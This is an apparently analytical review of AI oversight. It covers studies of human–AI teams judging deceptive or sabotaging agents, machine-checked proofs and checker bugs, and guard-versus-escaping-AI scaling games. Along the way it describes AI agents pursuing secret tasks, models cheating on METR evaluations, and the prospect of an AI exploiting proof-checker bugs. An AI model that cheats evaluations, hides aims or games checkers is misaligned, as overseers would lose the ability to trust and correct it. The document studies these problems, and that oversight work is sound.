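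GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on those 952 questions, the human majority 49.9%, and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid got four more questions right than the AI alone, but the study was much too small to detect such a difference. Xu and colleagues estimate that a real gain of this size would have given a significant result only 5.4% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no gain.

The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, or 8.9%. The hybrid sent only 9 of these to people. It chose which questions to send based on the AI's confidence, which averaged 65% on the 85 questions, compared with 77% to 81% on questions the AI got right and 52% on questions that both got wrong. Low confidence therefore mostly picked out questions that people couldn't answer either. The hybrid would have reached only 69.5% even with the best possible confidence cut-off, chosen using the correct answers.

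### Showing the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. One form of help showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from agreeing with the AI when it was right.

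| 122 low-confidence questions | Unaided raters | Raters shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The 5-point gain in cases where the AI was wrong could easily be chance. Some of it may come from raters copying the AI's second suggestion when it happened to be right. Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they weren't very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

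Voting without assistance achieved much of the same improvement. The majority vote was right on 43 of the 122 questions when raters were unaided and 47 when they had assistance. The AI alone was right on 46.

Xu and colleagues read the individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. For example, a rater answering a question about a long story can look for the passage that supports the suggested answer. Suggestions did harm on tedious puzzles, where raters seemed to accept wrong answers to avoid working through the steps. They also did harm on matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funniest, where people might have done better by trusting their own judgment.

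### Splitting a question into parts

In the other form of assistance, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked for questions that combined several smaller ones, such as finding a politician from two facts about their career. On 20 web-search questions, the majority was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI alone also scored 62.5%, and people had answered only 0.5% of the smaller questions. On graduate-level science, where the parts depend on each other, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

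Delegation produced the wrong final answer on all 17 of the deception questions, out of 122 questions in total. Each of the 17 asked raters to decide from a transcript whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. A majority of unaided raters was right on 9 of them, and the AI was right on 14.

When GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions, it left out the original question. Given a transcript of an AI tutor with a hidden aim giving gardening advice, it wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor had a hidden aim. Given transcripts of agents that may have been carrying out a secret task alongside their official one, it wrote questions about the official work and answered almost all of them itself with high confidence. A score of zero out of 17 is much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the final answers probably didn't address the original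 question at all.

Checking for deception is hard to split into parts because the evidence often lies in how the parts fit together. For example, each piece of gardening advice in a conversation can be sound while the whole conversation leads the user toward harm. Xu and colleagues suggest asking about the assistant's behaviour at each stage, or showing people the whole transcript with suspicious passages marked.

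### Why confidence gave no signal on deception

Researchers measure how useful a confidence score is by how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect scores would give 1 and random ones 0.5. GPT-5-mini's confidence scores gave about 0.8 on the mixed set of questions but only about 0.5 on the 306 deception items. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and none did noticeably better. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it leaves right and wrong answers in much the same order.

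The model's confidence probably stayed high because it missed the same clue on every run. When Shi and colleagues later analyzed some of the same transcripts with a different model, it gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the sabotage items. They also trained a copy of that model to predict whether its own answers were right. On the deception items, this scored 0.73, compared with 0.62 for counting repeated answers, so the model may contain information about whether its answers are right even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

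Some of the "confident errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. Xu and colleagues counted an agent as innocent if it had not completed its hidden task, so a judge would lose a point for calling an agent suspicious if it had tried the task and failed. Shi and colleagues found one transcript that seems to have this problem. Nobody has reported how many others there are.

### Assistance on eight safety tasks

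In October 2026, Shi and colleagues followed up with 3,957 items from eight sets of safety-relevant tasks. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three raters judged each item unaided, three judged it with one form of assistance, and three with another. The researchers compared the majority judgement in each group of three with the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

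Unaided people scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. An oracle that chose the better of their two answers to each question would score 78.0%. Sonnet led by only 2.8 points, whereas the AI in Xu and colleagues' test led by 19.

One form of assistance showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. The other was an improved version of subtask delegation, run by Gemini. It stated the overall aim first and explained how each part related to it. Delegation no longer failed on deception. People who used it scored 48.0% on 371 items about deceptive messages, compared with 46.9% for unaided people.

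Assistance changed overall accuracy very little, but it greatly changed which items people got right.

| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Unaided people correctly answered about 500 of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 280 for people who saw Sonnet's suggestions. Hiding the ranking didn't prevent this drop. On the deceptive messages, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one. Sonnet presumably gave more persuasive reasons for its top-ranked answer than for the right one.

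Subtasks could steer people just as effectively. In one item, a user had asked whether music can be harmful, and raters had to pick the reply the user preferred. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that one, and all three unaided raters picked it. Gemini had broken the task into smaller questions and answered them, including whether the user had mentioned a film and whether the reply contained an irrelevant reference. All three raters who saw these questions and answers chose the other reply, as did the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions. The film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the models could see.

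Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. On web-search questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points, largely because the assistant, unlike the version of Sonnet tested alone, could not search the web. There were too few of these web-search questions to explain the overall loss of corrections.

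### Choosing between the human and the AI

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Routing still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

Some gains don't show up in the average. Across all test items, the best router for Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That is only about 30 more correct answers, while an oracle would have gained 382.

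Confidence was again a poor guide in the cases that mattered most for safety. Sonnet wrongly accepted 39 unsafe household tasks that people rightly refused, and because it gave the same answer in all five runs, one of the main routers kept its answer. Another router used a model to read each question and decide who should answer it, based on patterns Xu and colleagues had found. For instance, people had seemed better at noticing social manipulation, and AI better at noticing technical threats. On average, this router did no better than the AI alone.

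### How many human successes were luck?

Shi and colleagues describe the opportunity as large, because people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items. But some of those successes were lucky guesses. When the AI gets a two-answer question wrong, someone guessing at random will be right half the time. The oracle counts each lucky guess as a chance to correct the AI, although no real router could predict which guesses would be right.

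The paper's appendix gives accuracy for each task on the 3,163 test items, which is enough to work out how well people did on the items Sonnet got wrong. Four of the eight tasks had two options.

| Two-option task | Sonnet's errors | People right on these | Coin right on these (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply the user preferred | 192 | 70 | 96 |
| Is the message deceptive? | 198 | 55 | 99 |
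| Should the robot refuse? | 111 | 51 | 55.5 |
| Is the agent's behaviour suspicious? | 33 | 17 | 16.5 |
| Total | 534 | 193 | 267 |

These tasks account for 193 of the 382 items in the opportunity, whereas coin flips would have produced 267. An oracle choosing between Sonnet's answers and coin flips would therefore score higher than one choosing between Sonnet's answers and the raters'. The raters may not have been guessing on every item, but this half of the opportunity is no evidence that they knew something Sonnet didn't.

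The same problem affects another of the paper's arguments. Shi and colleagues argue that people make a better partner for Sonnet than Gemini does because people's errors overlap less with Sonnet's. But errors in answers chosen by coin flip would overlap even less, so low overlap alone doesn't show that people are the better partner.

One way to estimate how much of the opportunity reflects knowledge is the correction for guessing that examiners use on multiple-choice tests. It assumes that anyone who doesn't know an answer picks at random:

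known answers ≈ right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1).

On Sonnet's errors in the four two-option tasks, the formula gives one for the suspicious agents task and a negative number for each of the other three. The largest remaining task tested cultural knowledge, and in practice its questions nearly always had one true answer out of four. People were right on 134 of Sonnet's 334 errors there, so the formula gives 134 − 200 ÷ 3, or about 67. The web-search questions had no options to guess from, so all 24 successes can count. Adding every success on the last two tasks, uncorrected, brings the total to about 123 of 382. On this estimate, about a third of the opportunity remains, or 4 points instead of 12.

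The formula is too harsh in one respect, because it treats people who are wrong as unlucky guessers when they have often been misled. On most items in the robot task, for example, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Luck would not produce such a lopsided result. People were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. Even so, overriding Sonnet whenever people refused would have gained a net 33 items.

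The appendix describes three other patterns that a router might use:

- When Sonnet marked several cultural answers as true, following people instead would have gained 73 items.
- When Sonnet called a trading assistant's report deceptive and people didn't, following people would have gained 27.
- When the two replies to a user were nearly identical, following people would have gained 17.

Together with the robot rule, these would add 150 right answers, or 4.7 points. This is close to the other estimate but probably too high, because the patterns come from the same answers used to count the gains. Some of the gains don't need people. Nearly all the cultural questions had exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet that would probably fix many of its errors. On the robot task, Gemini alone scored 83.6%, close to people's 84.7%, while Sonnet scored 78.3%.

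Luck may explain even more of the promise that Xu and colleagues saw in deception detection. GPT-5-mini made 49 errors on the deception test items. People were right on 28 of them, while random guessing would have been right on about 24 or 25. On the sabotage transcripts, which seemed to offer the biggest opportunity of any task, people were right on 14 of 27.

Part of the fall in corrections from 36.7% to 20.6% may be sensible behaviour, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. An unaided rater who has no idea whether a message is deceptive will be right on half of the AI's errors by chance. If they copy the AI instead, they get all of those items wrong, but they get every item right that the AI gets right. A drop in accuracy is harder to excuse on unsafe robot plans described in detail, where unaided people were right 89.7% of the time and clearly weren't guessing. Their accuracy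 fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

### Evidence from routing between AI models

Researchers who route questions between AI models, rather than between people and AI, have met the same difficulty. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) warns that when answers vary at random, the score of an oracle that counts any right answer is not evidence that a router could match it. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of questions. An oracle would have scored 10 to 31 points higher than the best model, but the best router that saw only the question recovered just 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. The best router between Sonnet and unaided people recovered about 8%, so low recovery isn't unique to human judgement.

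*The Routing Plateau* (2026) asked nine models each question ten times and gave a model credit only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score hardly changed, which suggests that the models differed in which questions they could reliably answer, not just in luck, and that the routers couldn't tell which model to pick for each question.

Researchers could run a similar test on people by giving a new group of raters the items that Sonnet got wrong and a first group of people got right. If the first group had guessed on a two-option item, the new group would be right about half the time. If the first group had known the answer, the new group would usually be right too. This would cost little, since the whole set has only about 500 such items.

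### Tasks chosen because AI did badly

Shi and colleagues considered more than forty existing tests and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. This makes sense for studying how to combine people and AI, but it means the 12.7% describes tasks on which AI does badly. High AI scores were the most common reason for rejecting a test. For example, they rejected a test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, so the opportunity there could not have exceeded 4.2%.

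Xu and colleagues, by contrast, looked for tasks on which AI did much better than ordinary people, so people had less to add. The difference between the two studies' opportunities, 8.9% and 12.7%, may therefore be due more to how the researchers chose tasks than to the people or models.

### The raters and the comparisons

Both studies used lay raters, who poorly represent the engineers and outside experts who judge whether a model is safe. Experts would guess less often and might catch errors that lay raters can't, particularly in science. Xu and colleagues also let their "unaided" raters use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some raters may have consulted a chatbot that made the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, which would have reduced the opportunity.

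Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to work with or without assistance, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who was in them. Some groups were very small. On the robot task, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, about 175 each, and 21 made those with suggested answers. A few unusually careful people in the unaided group could partly explain the apparent loss of vigilance on unsafe plans. The fall in corrections across all eight tasks is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with both forms of assistance and because, at Google DeepMind, showing raters the AI's verdict also made them catch fewer of its errors.

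## Machine-checked proofs

Raters in Shi and colleagues' study made far fewer corrections when an AI helped them judge its answers. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof checker, a program that tests every step of an argument. In November 2026 they accepted an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read, after several such programs had checked it. This is the clearest case so far of people keeping up with a system whose work they could not check themselves.

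### What a proof checker does

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, down to the foundations of mathematics. A person could in theory check one by hand, but formal proofs have so many steps that computers generally do it, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians. Its kernel, a small program at its centre, tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks.

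A simple example uses a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The claim is that applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 27, reaches 1. The proof is the list of numbers this produces, which begins 27, 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. A checker tests that each number follows from the one before and that the last is 1. A person has to read only the rule and the claim. The claim "every number up to a million reaches 1" is only a few words longer, but a proof that writes out every list has over 100 million steps.

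Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, also fits on one line. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages, and mathematicians spent months verifying it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof in Lean in 11 days. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and an earlier one, of a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

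Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. A careless author might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

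The overseer also has to check that the author added no extra assumptions. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code full time at 200 lines an hour would take a person more than 40 years.

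The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why by answering four questions Buzzard had posted the week before.

| Question | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Nothing | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement in Mathlib |
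| Does the code compile? | Lean compiled it without errors | Dozens of people ran it and got the same output |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the statements and found them identical | Volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it | They chose the checkers and ran them |

The only mathematics that people had to inspect was therefore the statement and the definitions behind it. The statement is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the input has real part ½, unless it is a negative even integer or 1. (The function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have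 worded it to suit the proof.

The checkers worked from an exported copy that contained only the proof. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so malicious code in an AI-written file might otherwise have interfered with the check.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and an independent checker, nanoda, found no errors. Rubinstein used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to operate the checkers but not to judge the proof, which would have been a problem. Anyone can repeat the run with the published scripts.

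Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The theorem statements were unchanged, so people had nothing new to inspect. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

Mathematicians were certain of the result long before they understood it. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. An overseer needs such an explanation to learn something from the proof, but not to know whether the theorem is true.

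### Bugs in the checker

A kernel can contain mistakes too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving and tripling rule above reaches 1 from every starting number. Both Lean and nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual type of definition, and that a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same expression through. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

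In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the effort, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then searched Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, and de Moura says that the second checker nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the bugs were found by a deliberate search rather than in a real proof.

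Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The communities used con-leche to check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is somewhat circular because Claude wrote both. But they also used checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, and a false proof would have had to get past every one.

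An AI might look for a bug in the checker because that is easier than finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) because he has seen no AI agent try it without being asked. Overseers shouldn't count on that lasting, and running several checkers takes little effort.

### What a proof says about software

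The same method works for computer code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

Programmers often look for crashes with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude proved 239 of them. Each proof establishes that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

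The proof covers every input up to the length limit, which testing could never do. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all.

But the property is narrow. A library that turned every photograph black would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. The proof also covers only the parts of the library that the test calls, in a program that does one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most laptops use other chips, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired code, which some users may not have installed.

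OpenNET's Russian report on the project (2026) says that while searching for proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This is a stronger guarantee than that the code won't crash, and it was possible because the standard already specified what the code should do.

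### Why the method scales

The human effort needed to review a machine-checked proof depends on the length of the statement and its definitions. If an AI writes a proof eight times as long, the computer has more to check, but people still read the same statement. With ordinary code, by contrast, eight times as much output leaves reviewers an eighth of the time for each line.

The statements and definitions that people must review in a machine-checked proof can be long. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that they took most of the human work and needed dozens of rounds of review. A theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

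Some statements in pure mathematics need even more. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them, which gives some reassurance, but much less than an expert's reading would.

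Proofs can also be too large for the computers that check them. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. De Moura says that people are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which the current way of running outside checkers can't handle. Better software and bigger computers could probably solve this, but they wouldn't shorten the definitions that people have to read.

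### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement is the one its readers care about. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, omits one generalisation for this reason. Mathlib's definition of the relevant function returns zero in places where the usual formula doesn't apply, and these extra zeros would make the obvious formal statement false even if the generalisation is true of the actual function.

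Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily have thought so.

A written proof can also differ from its formal version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about fluid flow does not match the written argument. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but it does not show that the argument people read is correct.

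With software, writing down what the code should do is often harder. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing a model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but Succinct's experience supports their argument. The Ethereum Foundation, which backs the cryptocurrency network of that name, lists what users must still trust in one such project, including the description of the chip, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves.

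### Can anyone prove that an AI will behave well?

Some researchers hope to extend these guarantees from an AI's code to its actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal description of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within them. The AI could do most of the proving while people concentrated on the model and the description. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* includes the hopeful argument that scientists in many fields, such as chemical physics, are already writing their basic theories in Lean.

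Practitioners are more doubtful. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that much of the current enthusiasm rests on the false assumption that formal work can't be sloppy. Modeling the world in which an AI acts is a larger obstacle. Engineers can describe a chip almost completely because they designed it to follow a specification, but nobody has a comparable description of a person reading an email, even though an AI can do a great deal of harm by email.

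Honesty, for example, would be hard to describe formally. To enforce a rule that an AI must never state anything false, a checker would need formal definitions of everything the AI might talk about, and the AI could still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention. A rule against intending to deceive would require someone to find intentions among the billions of numbers that make up a neural network. A checker also cannot determine whether a result is worth having, which is one reason research tasks without clear criteria remain hard to supervise.

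Formal guarantees look more promising for the limits people place around an AI. "This agent can't write files outside this folder" is a claim about software, and engineers could plausibly prove it for a well-designed system. They could also prove that an agent can send email only to addresses on an approved list. An overseer would still have to judge whether the agent tells those people the truth.

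## How fast the gap grows and how much time augmentation buys

Proof checkers let people keep up with AI on claims that someone can state formally. Most oversight still depends on human judgement, and AI systems improve every few months, so an augmentation that works today may not be enough next year. How long it remains enough depends on how much it helps overseers and how fast the capability gap grows.

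### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between two players of unequal ability. A guard tries to catch or contain an AI, and a stronger player called Houdini tries to get past the guard. Each has an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. If the guard's score is G and Houdini's is H,

P(guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400)).

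A guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the guard's rating and Houdini's. A guard level with Houdini wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Skill at a particular game depends on general ability only between a minimum and a maximum. Below the minimum, extra ability makes no difference, since a toddler loses every game of chess. Above the maximum it stops helping, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. In between, the model assumes that skill rises linearly with general ability. If the line is steeper for guards than for Houdinis, raising both sides' general ability by the same amount helps the guard.

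Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to 14 language models in four games. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

| Game | The guard's task | Whose skill rises faster with ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
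| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance.

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if a game favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the guard's chance of success. The guard has a 24% chance of winning each step and a 6% chance of winning both. Nesting helps when the game favours the guard. Suppose guards are rated 800 points above equally able Houdinis, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. Against a system 1,000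 points more able, the guard wins 24% of the time with one step and 86% with six. The rates in the table use the best number of steps.

The figures for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the models' ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377. The code result looks especially uncertain. Even the strongest Houdinis hardly ever beat the weakest guards more than half the time, and stronger Houdinis did better because more of their planted flaws worked, not because they hid them better. That advantage should run out once every planted flaw works, but the 10.0% was calculated as if it continues.

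The most important omission is human overseers. Language models from early 2025 or earlier played every role, and the researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave. The analysis does not account for a guard who gets tired or can read only so many pages a day. Nobody knows how a person would score in these games, but a person's score would not rise with each new model release.

### A simple timing sum

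Suppose an augmentation adds a points to an overseer's score once, and the gap grows by r points a year. The gap is back to its old size after

time bought = a ÷ r years.

If a is 50 points and r is 200 points a year, augmentation delays the overseer's decline by three months. An overseer who was 200 points behind and won 24% of the time now wins 30%, but is back to 24% three months later. The win rate then keeps falling, reaching each level three months later than it would have without augmentation.

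A good aid could realistically add 50 Elo points. At Google DeepMind, search results with quotations raised raters' accuracy on doubtful sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. If each sentence is treated as a contest that the rater wins by judging it correctly, that gain equals 50 points under the Elo formula. Modafinil might raise accuracy by one percentage point, from 75% to 76%, which would add about 9 points and buy 17 days.

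An augmentation that takes d years to arrive has to add r × d points just to bring the gap back to today's size. For embryo selection, which would take about twenty years, that would be 4,000 points.

### The latest measured rate

The 200 points a year is only an illustration. METR instead measures progress by the length of task that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would take, and the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself.

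METR's plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update it describes, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

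The pace was slower from 2019 through 2025, at a little less than two doublings a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model.

An overseer's reach could be measured in the same way, as the longest task whose result they can reliably check. If an augmentation multiplies that length by m,

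time bought = doubling time × log₂(m).

| Longest checkable task becomes | Time bought at one doubling every four months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long | 17 days |
| 1.5 times as long | 2.3 months |
| Twice as long | 4 months |
| Eight times as long | 1 year |

None of the studies in earlier sections measured overseers like this, so the table can't rank them. It does show that even a very good one-off gain gives overseers only months. Progress could also speed up. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the rate in the table doubled, every figure in its right-hand column would halve.

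### How far to trust the rate

The doubling time is better established than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is less than two weeks for a four-month doubling time. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. METR may also have given harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

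Cheating by the models is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress. METR also considered its old set of tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, far below the higher figure.

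The timing calculation also assumes that every doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The steps are closer to equal above half an hour, the range that matters for current models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A model that scores higher is probably better, but we can't tell from the score how much better. If Lewis is right, the calculation gives a rough order of magnitude at most. It would still be hard to argue that progress has stalled, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a separate index of capabilities, above what an earlier trend predicted.

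The gap also grows faster on some kinds of work than on others. In METR's update, models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People may still be ahead on such work.

### If the assistants improve too

The timing sum treats augmentation as a single gain, which is right for a drug but may be wrong for an AI assistant. Each new generation of models makes better assistants as well as more capable systems to supervise. If better assistants add s points a year to the overseer,

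time bought = a ÷ (r − s).

With a at 50, r at 200 and s at 150, the time bought rises from three months to a year. If s equals r, the gap stops growing. The possibility that s could match r is the best reason to think that people could keep up. Engels and colleagues' results partly support it, since general ability helped the guard more than it helped Houdini in three of their four games.

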